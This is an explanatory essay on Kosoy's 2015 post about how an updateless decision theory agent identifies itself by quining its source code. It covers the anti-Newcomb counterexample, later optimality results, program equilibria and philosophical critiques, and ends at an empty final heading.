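# Identity and Quining in Updateless Decision Theory: Squark's 2015 Post

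## How an updateless agent refers to itself through its source code

On 17 March 2015 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, published *Identity and quining in UDT* on the discussion site LessWrong. The short essay is about updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal for how a computer program should make choices in a world that may contain copies or predictions of that program. Kosoy argues that such an agent identifies itself in the world only by its source code, that this is too little information, and that in at least one problem the agent earns less than a cruder agent would. Her remedy is to have the agent reason from what the person or program that built it would have wanted to build.

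### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should take, given its beliefs and aims. Theories that agree on most everyday choices disagree on Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an excellent record, called Omega in this literature, sets two boxes before a player. The first always holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if Omega has predicted that the player will take only that box, and nothing if Omega has predicted that the player will take both. The player then takes either the second box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

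| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best causal effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot physically influence. Omega has already prepared the boxes, so the agent assigns the same probability *p* to the second box being full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If *p* is 1%, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every value of *p*, so the agent takes both boxes, and it usually gets $1,000 because Omega predicted this choice.

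The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks two-boxing is correct even in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the player can see into both boxes. He grants that nearly all one-boxers in this variant get a million dollars and most two-boxers do not. He sees this as a fact about whom the predictor rewards, and holds that a two-boxer still gets $1,000 more than they would have by one-boxing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. He illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Someone who knows exactly how both machines work but has not done the multiplication is uncertain about a result that arithmetic already determines,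 which is called logical uncertainty. When the display on Mars shows 56,088, that person also learns what the display on Venus shows, though no signal has passed between the planets. If Omega predicts by running the player's own decision procedure, the prediction and the choice match for the same reason the two displays do, so a TDT agent one-boxes.

### Wei Dai's proposal

Yudkowsky wrote that summary partly in answer to Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer who had posted his own proposal earlier in 2009. In that proposal, which became UDT, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision program S. The program has access to its own source code and to a string of bits X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y.

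Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z. He starts with purely mathematical consequences. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y, which changes the program's later steps. S's output also affects programs that don't contain S but contain a routine whose output depends logically on S's, such as one that always returns the first bit of S's output.

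Dai also treats the physical world as a program, a long computation P with S somewhere inside it, and he translates the agent's preferences about the world into preferences about how P runs. P is a *world program*, which Kosoy calls the universe. An agent that is unsure which world it inhabits has a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3, ..., and a utility function over the ways they might all run. For each candidate output Y, the agent estimates how probable each combination of runs would be if S returned Y on X, and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected utility. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" and does not specify. He counted this component among the open problems, along with how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs.

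The agent is called "updateless" because it never uses X to revise the probabilities of the world programs. Another thought experiment, counterfactual mugging, shows what difference this makes. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it has no reason to care about tails, so it keeps its money. Dai's agent still weighs both branches. In his version it starts with $100, so if it is the kind of agent that pays, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing would leave it with $100 either way, so it pays.

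Dai soon found a fault in choosing one output at a time. Suppose two copies of the agent receive the inputs "1" and "2", each must pick A or B, and they win only if they pick differently. The first copy can consider what follows if S returns A on input "1", but that depends on what S returns on input "2", which is not yet determined. A and B look equally good to both copies. *UDT1.01*, a later post on the theory, reprints a passage in which Dai conceded he had assumed that good local choices would somehow produce good overall strategies.

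His revision, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a *policy*, a complete mapping from every possible input to an output. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the program computes the expected utility of every possible mapping *f*, finds the best one, *f**, and returns *f**(X) when it receives X. Finding *f** doesn't require X, so an agent that remembers *f** never has to repeat the calculation. The two copies can now win with the policy "A on 1, B on 2" or its reverse. They need the same rule for breaking the tie, which they have because they run the same code. Researchers still work with several versions of the theory. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use them to study when agents keep their properties over time.

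### How a program gets hold of its own text

S needs a description of itself to find the places where a world program depends on it. The program cannot contain a plain copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Russ Cox describes a version of this obstacle in *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010), where he sets out to write a program that prints its own text. The instruction `print 'hello'` prints only the word hello, and a longer instruction that prints `print 'hello'` is also longer than its output.

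The way out is a template. The programmer writes the text with a gap in it, and has the program fill the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. Cox gives an example in plain English:

> Print this, followed by its quotation: "Print this, followed by its quotation:"

"This" refers to the phrase in quotation marks. Printing that phrase without quotation marks gives the first half of the command, and printing it again with them gives the second half. The result matches the command letter for letter. The command contains the same six words twice, once as an instruction and once as the text the instruction acts on, but it doesn't contain a full copy of itself.

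Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Tychonievich (2012), in *A step toward undecidability*, credits the word to Douglas Hofstadter and describes the technique as self-reference that needs no notion of "self". He also points out that a program can do more with its text than print it. For example, suppose the instruction "Study this, followed by its quotation, then choose a box:" is followed by the same phrase in quotation marks. Someone following the instruction would assemble its complete text, then choose a box with that text available. A UDT agent does the same with computer code, and *quining* here refers to this use of the technique.

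Dai had something like this in mind from the start, though his notation obscured it. His examples simply write S wherever the agent occurs in the world. Vladimir Nesov, who also worked on these theories, at first took S for a label that whoever wrote the problem had attached to the agent's locations. Dai corrected him, explaining that S stands for the agent's actual code, which the agent knows through a quining-type trick, and that nobody tells the agent where in the world it is. If S were a special symbol for "me", whoever wrote the problem would already have decided which parts of the world count as the agent, whereas an agent with only its code has to work that out for itself. Dai admitted that his method for doing so had problems he could not yet solve.

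### An agent that proves what its choices yield

Newcomb's problem makes a very short world program. Let A be the agent, and let it return 1 for taking the second box alone and 2 for taking both:

```
def U():
    second = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # Omega's prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # the player's choice
        return second
    return second + 1000
```

U calls A twice. The first call determines what Omega puts in the second box, and the second makes the actual choice. Both calls run the same deterministic program on the same (empty) input, so they return the same number. If that number is 1, U returns 1,000,000, and if it is 2, U returns 1,000. The $1,001,000 payoff in the table above cannot occur, because it would require the two calls to return different numbers.

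It is odd to ask what A should look like inside so that it returns 1, because A is a fixed program and only one of its two "possible" outputs will ever occur. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call suppositions about the other output counterpossibles, since they are logically impossible and not just false. One of their attempts relies on a search for proofs, an approach Vladimir Slepnev had tried on LessWrong some years before. In Slepnev's first version, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, that a given action implies a given payoff, and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. The maximum length was arbitrary and not determined by the world program.

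His second version, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which builds on an idea he shared with Nesov, does away with the limit. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers correctly whether any program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of some statement stops exactly when there is one, so the oracle can also tell the agent whether a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves the statement. The agent has the source code of both A and U, and proceeds as follows:

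1. If the system proves that A does not return some action *a*, return *a* at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action *a*, find a payoff *u* such that the system proves "if A returns *a*, then U returns *u*". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff from step 2.

On Newcomb's problem this agent takes one box. The system can prove "if A returns 1, U returns 1,000,000" and "if A returns 2, U returns 1,000" from the text of U alone. Suppose it also proved a conflicting statement, such as "if A returns 1, U returns 42". U cannot return both numbers, so the system would then prove that A does not return 1. Step 1 would then make A return 1, so the system would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen as long as the system proves only truths, and the same reasoning rules out conflicting statements about A returning 2. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000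 with 1,000 and returns 1.

Without step 1, which looks perverse, an agent that proved it will two-box could also prove that one-boxing yields nothing, because a false supposition implies anything. It might then two-box for that reason. Step 1 ensures that a proof system that proves only true statements can never prove in advance that the agent will reject an action, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking that action.

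### Kosoy's formula for UDT

No real machine has a halting oracle. An agent with limited computing time has to settle for probabilities about logical facts it cannot work out, and Kosoy states UDT in those terms. In the comments under her post she describes logical uncertainty as a way of spending a certain amount of computation to assign probabilities to the results of a larger one. The post's formula (1), with slightly different letters, is:

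> A(x) = f\*(x), where f\* is the policy f that maximizes E[ U() | A(y) = f(y) for all inputs y ]

A is the agent's program and *x* is the input it has actually received. A policy *f* assigns one output to each possible input *y*, and the maximum runs over all such policies. U() is the utility that the world program returns. The parentheses are empty because the program already contains everything that matters, including the agent, and so takes no input. E is an expected value, an average over the outcomes that the agent's logical uncertainty leaves open. The vertical bar means that the agent takes this average assuming that A's outputs agree with *f* on every input. The agent therefore estimates the utility of each policy assuming that A follows it, picks the best one, and outputs what that policy assigns to *x*. Newcomb's problem has a single empty input, so there are two policies, worth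 $1,000,000 and $1,000.

A appears on both sides of the formula, so its definition refers to itself. If the agent had to run A to find out what A does, it would never finish. Quining avoids this problem because the A on the right stands for the program's source code. The agent constructs its own code, including this formula, and reasons about what the world program would return if a program with that code behaved like *f*.

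U does not mark which part of the world is the agent, so only the assumption about A connects the agent's choice to the world. The agent treats any part of U whose output changes with that assumption as under its control. Kosoy explains the benefit in the same comments. The agent cannot predict its own action before it acts, but if it notices a copy of itself, it can infer that the copy computes the same function. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the million because it treats Omega's simulation as another place where it decides. It would treat any other program with its code the same way, regardless of who put it there or why. Kosoy's objection starts from the position of the engineer who built the AI and knows that it is running inside a particular robot, which is knowledge that formula (1) does not use.

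## A problem in which identity by source code loses

Kosoy changes one detail of Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the second box by the usual rule, except that it never simulates the player. It simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. Kosoy calls this the *UDT anti-Newcomb problem*. Its world program differs from the ordinary one in a single call:

```
def U():
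    second = 1000000 if UDT() == 1 else 0  # Omega's simulation
    if A() == 1:                           # the player's choice
        return second
    return second + 1000
```

UDT is a fixed program here, and A is whatever program the player runs. If the player is a UDT agent, A and UDT are the same program and U is Newcomb's problem again, so the agent takes one box. The simulated agent reasons the same way, so the second box is full for every player. A CDT agent always takes both boxes, and here it finds money in both.

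| Player | Simulated UDT agent takes | Player takes | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | second box only | second box only | $1,000,000 |
| CDT agent | second box only | both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The larger sum appears in *Identity and quining in UDT* as "$1,000,1000", which is a misprint.

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post by the LessWrong user drnickbone, describes nearly the same situation, and Kosoy added a link to it after drnickbone pointed out the similarity. In drnickbone's Problem 1, Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and that it filled the second box only if that agent took one box. A TDT player treats its own choice and the simulated one as linked, so it takes one box. Any other player can work out what the simulated agent did and safely take both. The gap is small with the usual amounts, but drnickbone notes that the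 first box could hold anything up to $1,000,000, so the other players could earn up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

In Problem 2, Omega simulates a TDT agent choosing among ten boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the box the agent is least likely to take. If there is a tie, Omega uses the lowest-numbered of the tied boxes. A TDT player can do no better than pick at random and win 10% of the time, while any other player can work out that this makes all ten boxes tie, and so take box 1.

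### Why a UDT agent would rewrite itself

Kosoy concludes that UDT is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would sometimes choose to replace it with a different theory. Suppose the player can rewrite its own code before it chooses. Omega's simulation still runs the original UDT code and still takes one box, so a player that turns itself into a two-boxer gains $1,000. (The simulated agent must not get the same offer. If it did, it would turn into a two-boxer too, and the second box would be empty.)

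This is awkward for UDT, because its supporters want an agent that already acts as it would have committed to act, and so never needs to rewrite itself. drnickbone had raised the same worry about TDT.

Kosoy adds that the problem doesn't support CDT. A CDT agent usually gets only $1,000 in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and it does well here only because Omega simulates someone else. If Omega simulated a CDT agent, the second box would be empty and nobody could get more than $1,000. CDT isn't reflectively consistent either, because a CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would want to turn itself into a one-boxer before Omega made its prediction.

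### Does every algorithm lose somewhere?

Two commenters, Manfred and KnaveOfAllTrades, thought the example proved too little. Manfred pointed out that Omega can "diagonalize" against any algorithm by working out what it would do and arranging the payoffs to make that the wrong choice. If every algorithm loses on some problem, it is fruitless to demand one that never loses, and the standard for a good algorithm has to be more generous. KnaveOfAllTrades imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a certain algorithm. The algorithm does badly there, but someone could invent such a world for any algorithm. KnaveOfAllTrades thought a failure matters only if some other algorithm does not fail in an analogous way.

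Kosoy replied with a distinction from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on TDT. A problem is *decision-determined* if the payoff depends only on the decisions an agent makes or would make, not on the algorithm that produces them. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because a player who takes one box gets the million whether the reason is silly or good. The proton beam problem is not, and neither is a problem drnickbone calls "Discrimination", in which Omega leaves the second box empty if it detects that the player runs TDT.

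The UDT anti-Newcomb problem is decision-determined. Omega never examines the player, and anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Because the payoff depends only on what the player does, the problem also belongs to a narrower class that Yudkowsky calls action-determined. Kosoy describes CDT as optimal for this narrower class and UDT as supposed to be optimal for all decision-determined problems. UDT therefore fails on a kind of problem that CDT can handle, which is a more specific objection than "every algorithm loses somewhere".

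Some readers of drnickbone's post still thought such problems unfair. One argued that everyone except the TDT agent knows they are not the agent in the simulation, and that the TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is rather than what it decides. Another commenter described a variant that treats the two theories alike. Omega tosses a coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills the second box if the simulated agent takes one box. TDT players take one box and average $500,000, while CDT players take both and average $501,000. A TDT player can't gain by taking both boxes, because the simulated TDT agent would then do the same and everyone would get $1,000.

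One reply to this variant was that CDT agents still make a mistake but pay less for it. If they also took one box, all players would get $1,000,000, so two-boxing costs them $499,000 on average. This is a good defense of TDT in the coin-toss variant, but it doesn't apply to Kosoy's problem, where two-boxing costs the CDT agent nothing.

### Can a random choice help?

Kosoy accepts that diagonalization also works within decision-determined problems. Her example uses XDT, a placeholder for the correct decision theory. The player picks one of several options, and Omega penalizes the player for picking the same option as a simulated XDT agent. If XDT always gives the same answer, XDT agents are always penalized, while all other agents can avoid the penalty.

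She avoids this problem by letting XDT use random bits. With ten options, an XDT agent picks each with 10% probability. Its choice then matches the simulated agent's choice a tenth of the time, and no other player can do better, because the simulated agent is equally likely to pick any option.

Another commenter, V_V, answered that Omega could predict the probabilities and penalize any particular set. Kosoy replied that this depends on whose probabilities Omega measures. If Omega runs copies of the player and penalizes a set of probabilities fixed in advance, the player knows which set to avoid. If Omega measures XDT's probabilities and penalizes the player for a likely choice, XDT can make all options equally likely, and all players do equally well.

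She then built a harder case herself, in which Omega measures both the player and XDT and penalizes a close match. An XDT player matches XDT by definition. To avoid the penalty, it needs random bits that all its copies share but Omega cannot obtain. Kosoy compares these to a password that the agent's builder generates before Omega copies the agent. The password could determine which probabilities the agent uses, so the agent would usually differ from an XDT agent without that password.

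V_V objected that this defeats the purpose of making Omega a predictor. Kosoy disagreed, because she wanted a theory that is optimal on as wide a natural class of problems as possible, and the remaining class still includes Newcomb's problem. But she had to give up the claim that the theory is optimal on all decision-determined problems, since optimality now requires a limit on what Omega can find out about the player.

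Even without the harder case, an agent that picks at random loses in drnickbone's ten-box problem, because Omega breaks the tie predictably and other players know where the money is. One commenter's suggestion also limits Omega, by requiring it to estimate the probabilities from repeated simulations. Omega could then no longer detect an exact tie, and the other players would lose their advantage.

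*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem in which random choice does not help. The player must take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

- If XDT permits only the transparent box, a rival who takes the opaque one gets $1,000 more than an XDT agent.
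- If XDT permits only the opaque box, XDT agents get nothing and a rival gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits both, including by a random choice, the opaque box is empty. A rival who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any XDT agent and may do better.

Whoever sets up the boxes has to work out only what XDT permits and needs no information about the player, so everyone faces the same options with the same causal effects. A standard defense of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is that one-boxers get richer because the predictor offers them better options. That defense is unavailable here.

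Skalse considers the reply that XDT agents and their rivals don't really face the same problem. Their surroundings and observations are identical, but agents that know which theory they follow use their own choices to draw different conclusions about the opaque box. If a fair comparison requires agents to have the same beliefs, this problem doesn't show XDT losing to its rivals. But that standard would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, since agents who can predict their own choices have different beliefs about the second box. Supporters of UDT who used this reply would therefore weaken one of their main arguments against CDT.

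### What researchers have proved about fair problems

In November 2014, a few months before Kosoy's post, Benya Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. The theorem is about *modal* agents, which choose by reasoning about what a formal system can prove, much as Slepnev's agent does. Fallenstein counts a problem as fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. If *a* and *b* stand for the actions of two agents, and P for the outcome, the condition is:

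> (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

For any modal decision theory T, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem that meets this condition. A player who does what T would do in this same problem gets the second-best outcome, and a player who does anything else gets the best. The problem's rules therefore refer to themselves, which a fixed-point theorem makes possible, much as quining does for a program. T gets the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best, so no modal theory, including the modal version of UDT, is optimal on every fair problem.

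Fallenstein also proved a result in UDT's favor. Modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. For every provably fair problem, there is a finite set of true axioms that, when added to ordinary arithmetic, makes modal UDT optimal on that problem. Each action in a fair problem has one outcome, so it is enough to add axioms that correctly state which outcome follows each action. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome, and it can't prove that any action leads to something better, because all its axioms are true.

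*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger version that compares modal UDT with any rival. On a provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's axioms can prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets for it. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a strong enough assumption about the consistency of arithmetic can replace special axioms for each problem.

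These results help explain the loss in the anti-Newcomb problem. If Omega simulates a modal UDT agent that uses only ordinary arithmetic, that same agent takes one box when it is the player. A modal UDT agent takes both boxes if it has as an extra axiom the true statement that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 in this problem. But Omega can simulate this second agent instead, and the agent will take one box in the new problem. Stronger axioms let a UDT agent outperform agents with weaker axioms, but they don't protect it from a problem built around its own code.

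The guarantee also doesn't cover problems in which the payoff depends on what someone can prove about the agent. For example, one world might reward an agent exactly when arithmetic proves that it will press a button, and another exactly when arithmetic proves that it won't. Always pressing wins in the first world and never pressing wins in the second, but no modal agent can win in both.

### When Omega simulates the correct theory

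In the *XDT anti-Newcomb problem*, Omega fills the second box according to what an XDT agent would do. Kosoy's boldest claim is that XDT agents should take both boxes and leave with $1,000, even though XDT is the correct theory by definition and one might expect its followers to leave with a million. Manfred thinks they should take one box.

| Player | If XDT agents take one box | If XDT agents take both |
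|---|---|---|
| XDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Another agent, taking one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Another agent, taking both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy looks at the problem from the position of the *precursor*, the programmer or program that builds the agent. Omega simulates XDT no matter what the precursor builds. If the precursor knows that XDT agents take both boxes, it knows that the second box is empty, and no program it could build would get more than $1,000. An XDT agent is then as good as any other. For Kosoy, the correct algorithm is the one that a rational precursor should build, meaning that it pays at least as much as any alternative.

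Manfred objects that this reasoning is circular. The second box is empty only if XDT agents take both boxes, and whether they should is the question being debated. An XDT agent's decision controls what Omega puts in the box, so the agent can get either $1,000,000 or $1,000 and should choose the larger sum.

Kosoy holds XDT's behavior fixed and compares the entries within a column of the table, while Manfred lets it vary and compares the two entries in the top row. Manfred eventually accepted Kosoy's definition of "correct" but thought she was looking for a fixed point while he was looking for a maximum. A fixed point here is a theory that a precursor would still choose to build, given that Omega simulates that theory. Two-boxing is a fixed point, but one-boxing is not, because a precursor that knew the second box was full would build a two-boxer and gain $1,000.

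Kosoy's view ensures that no other agent beats XDT in this problem, but every agent gets $1,000 when XDT agents could have had a million. Kosoy's reasoning looks like the CDT agent's reason for two-boxing, though Kosoy does not extend it to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. There, Omega simulates whatever agent the precursor builds, so the precursor has good reason to build a one-boxer.

On Manfred's view, XDT agents get their million, but a two-boxer gets $1,000 more, and a precursor that could build either would build the two-boxer. The correct theory would then have the fault that Kosoy found in UDT. Manfred can accept this because he never expected a good theory to win every comparison. He must also accept that an XDT agent should take one box while a CDT agent facing identical boxes does nothing wrong by taking both. Skalse finds a similar consequence hard to explain, because the rational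 choice would depend on which theory the agent already follows. He suspects that anyone who defends it will end up arguing that the two agents face different problems.

Skalse's own box problem is harder for Kosoy because no theory passes her test on it. If XDT agents take the transparent box, a precursor does better by building an agent that takes the opaque one. If XDT permits taking the opaque box, that box is empty, and a precursor does better by building an agent that always takes the transparent one. Kosoy would therefore have to exclude this problem from the class on which she wants XDT to be optimal, even though the payoff depends only on which box the player takes.

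## Copies, near copies and agents that cannot read their own code

A UDT agent misses out on $1,000 in the anti-Newcomb problem because it treats Omega's simulated player as itself. How often this happens in other problems depends on which programs the agent takes to be itself. Exact copies are the easiest to recognize.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both players are the same deterministic program with the same input, they must make the same move, so the program gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A CDT agent still defects because it treats its copy's move as fixed. A UDT agent cooperates because it recognizes that both players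 have its own source code, which it can check just by comparing two texts.

### Programs with different code and the same output

Comparing texts is not enough when Omega predicts the agent with a program that someone else wrote. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives this version of Newcomb's problem, where 1 again means taking one box and 2 means taking both:

```
def world2():
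    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor agent2() always returns the same number as agent(), but its code can look completely different. An agent that searched world2() for its own text would find only the call in the last line. It would treat the contents of the second box as fixed and take both boxes to gain another $1,000. But agent2() would also return 2, so the second box would be empty and the agent would get only $1,000 in total.

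If Nesov's agent can prove that agent() and agent2() return the same number, it can also prove that world2() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2. Nesov calls this pair of statements a "moral argument" for returning 1.

Nesov warns that an explicit label can mislead the agent. In a third version of the program, world3(action), the agent's action enters as a parameter, while agent2() still fills the box. The problem is the same, but the parameter draws attention to only one of the two places where the decision matters. He advises substituting the agent's code for the parameter and looking for every dependence from scratch.

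The example assumes the agent knows that the two programs agree. No general method can prove this for every pair of programs that agree. Without such a proof, Slepnev's proof-based agent would give up. Kosoy's formula would still return an answer, but it would depend on how strongly the agent's logical uncertainty linked the two programs.

### Alice and Bob

Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* discussed two programs, Alice and Bob, that both run TDT and whose source code differs only in a comment giving the program's name. Comments normally have no effect when a program runs, but these programs can read their own code and so can detect the difference.

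Omega announces that it simulated Alice and filled the second box accordingly. Alice's code matches the simulated code exactly, so Alice takes one box. Bob finds the different comment, concludes that it is not the simulated player, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. Alice and Bob then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter who proposed the example hoped each would summarize the other as "identical to me, except for a comment". They would then run the same algorithm on the same information, so they would make the same move and could both cooperate.

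Another commenter asked why Bob, which reads the same code both times, treats Alice as a separate agent in one problem and as a copy in the other. The reply was that Alice's code reads something different in each problem.

| | Alice compares itself with | Bob compares itself with |
|---|---|---|
| Omega simulated Alice | an identical program | a program with a different comment |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | a program with a different comment | a program with a different comment |

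This explanation works if we treat Alice and Bob as one function whose input is either "identical" or "different comment". In Omega's problem, the function can return one box for the first input and two boxes for the second. The simulated Alice receives "identical", so Bob's choice doesn't affect the second box. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players receive "different comment", so the function must return the same move for both.

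The cooperation depends on the programs ignoring their names, though. A function that also used the names could have Alice cooperate and Bob defect, or the reverse, which would benefit whoever defected. The thread contains a hope that the programs would discard the names, but no argument that they must.

Bob also needs to know whose code Omega ran. If Omega says only that it simulated some TDT agent, Bob could be the agent in the simulation, and one commenter argued that he must then take one box. If Omega simulates Bob instead, the roles are reversed and Alice gets the extra $1,000.

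### CliqueBots and program equilibrium

A commenter in the same thread warned that if TDT agents can tell themselves apart by a comment in their code, they may also stop cooperating with one another and become *CliqueBots*. A CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

CliqueBots are studied in program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses a move. Two CliqueBots in a Prisoner's Dilemma form an equilibrium, because a CliqueBot defects against any other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe such equilibria as extremely fragile. If two communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the versions defect on each other, even though both communities wanted to cooperate.

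One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This works even when the two programs' text differs, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that run their opponents. The simplest, from earlier work by Oesterheld, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

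When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright and all the others copy it. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. If the opponent always defects, the program still cooperates with it 5% of the time, so the opponent averages 1.1 with the payoffs above. It would have got 2 by cooperating.

The method can fail with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts 1.9 new simulations on average when ε is 5%. Each of those does the same, so the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work. If that opponent defects, the program can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

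The 2025 paper's solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the front of the sequence, so the count falls with each layer and the simulations stop. With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The paper proves that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot match the full range of equilibria available to programs that compare texts. In the basic version with small ε, however, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs stop with probability 1.

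These programs avoid the question of identity by responding to what another program does. They treat two programs that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs. This addresses the fragility of CliqueBots well, but it gives no general rule for what an agent should count as under its control.

### When one agent can simulate the other

Most pairs of agents are neither equivalent nor unrelated. In 2009 Dai found that the partial correlation between two similar agents can disappear when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn and the second sees the first one's move before choosing. If the second agent updates on this move, it has no uncertainty left about the other player, so the correlation disappears. The correlation remains if the second agent uses UDT, because a UDT agent doesn't update.

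Dai then gave the second player enough computing power to simulate the first and calculate its move. The second player is now certain of that move, and supposing that it chooses differently itself no longer changes this, so it defects. The first player expects this and also defects. Both get 1, so the extra computing power has made the second player worse off.

A later reader asked how the weaker player could foresee the stronger one's choice. The reader also suggested that the weaker player might not need to simulate anything. It might only need to reason that any player able to simulate it will conclude that their choices are unconnected.

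Another participant thought the second player shouldn't run the simulation, since it can often prove general facts about a program without running it. Dai replied that his agent doesn't choose whether to simulate. The "mathematical intuition" determines that, and the agent optimizes only its own output. Banning simulation would be a bad fix, because in rock-paper-scissors a player who can simulate the opponent clearly should.

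Dai's wider complaint was that nobody knew how to calculate the correlation between two agents unless they were identical or easily proved equivalent. Researchers have since developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Abram Demski, replying in 2019 to a critic of these theories, called logical induction significant progress. But he added that agents could so far use it only to work out what their choices would be evidence for, which isn't always what would happen if they made them.

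The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) criticizes a close relative of TDT and UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had proposed. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. The predictor does not run anything like the player's algorithm, so the theory seems to recommend two-boxing, though its supporters wanted to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

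Demski answers that the regularity may have an explanation that also involves the player's own reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is why they and the player two-box. If the player reasoned differently, those Scots might too, but a change in 10% of Scots may not be enough to change the prediction. He is also willing to accept two-boxing against some predictors this crude. This seems reasonable, though it means that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the prediction is made.

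### Is there a fact about which algorithm is running?

MacAskill's deeper objection is that physical objects may not run any particular algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If the foreign country uses the minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs is a matter of interpretation. Whether a predictor runs the player's algorithm would then also be a matter of interpretation, and so would the right choice of boxes.

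The foreign calculator is less of a problem for UDT than it looks. Suppose Omega's simulation displays every answer with the sign reversed. The world program must also include how Omega uses the display. If Omega fills the box when the display shows –1, the box is full exactly when the agent returns 1. The agent can work this out without deciding whether the simulation is the same algorithm. Dai's original proposal already covered programs whose output merely depends on the agent's output.

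But this assumes that someone has already translated the physical world into a program. MacAskill points out that most accounts of physical computation allow many mappings from physical states to computational ones, so a single process runs many algorithms. If some process in the US economy matched the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, the agent would have to suppose that a different choice of box would change the economy too. The objection is strong here, and Dai had listed the translation from physics to programs as an open problem.

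Demski agreed that this is a big challenge and that a successful account must not imply that every algorithm is running everywhere. He defended the search for such an account because other questions depend on it too. For example, if suffering depends on which computations occur in an organism, there must be a fact about which ones occur. This argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind. He also pointed to modal UDT as a small model in which an agent's options are well defined, though its world consists of logical formulas and so avoids the problem of translation. MacAskill allowed that very major work might overcome the indeterminacy, but he saw little reason to do it because he thought the theory's other faults would remain.

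### Agents that cannot read or check their code

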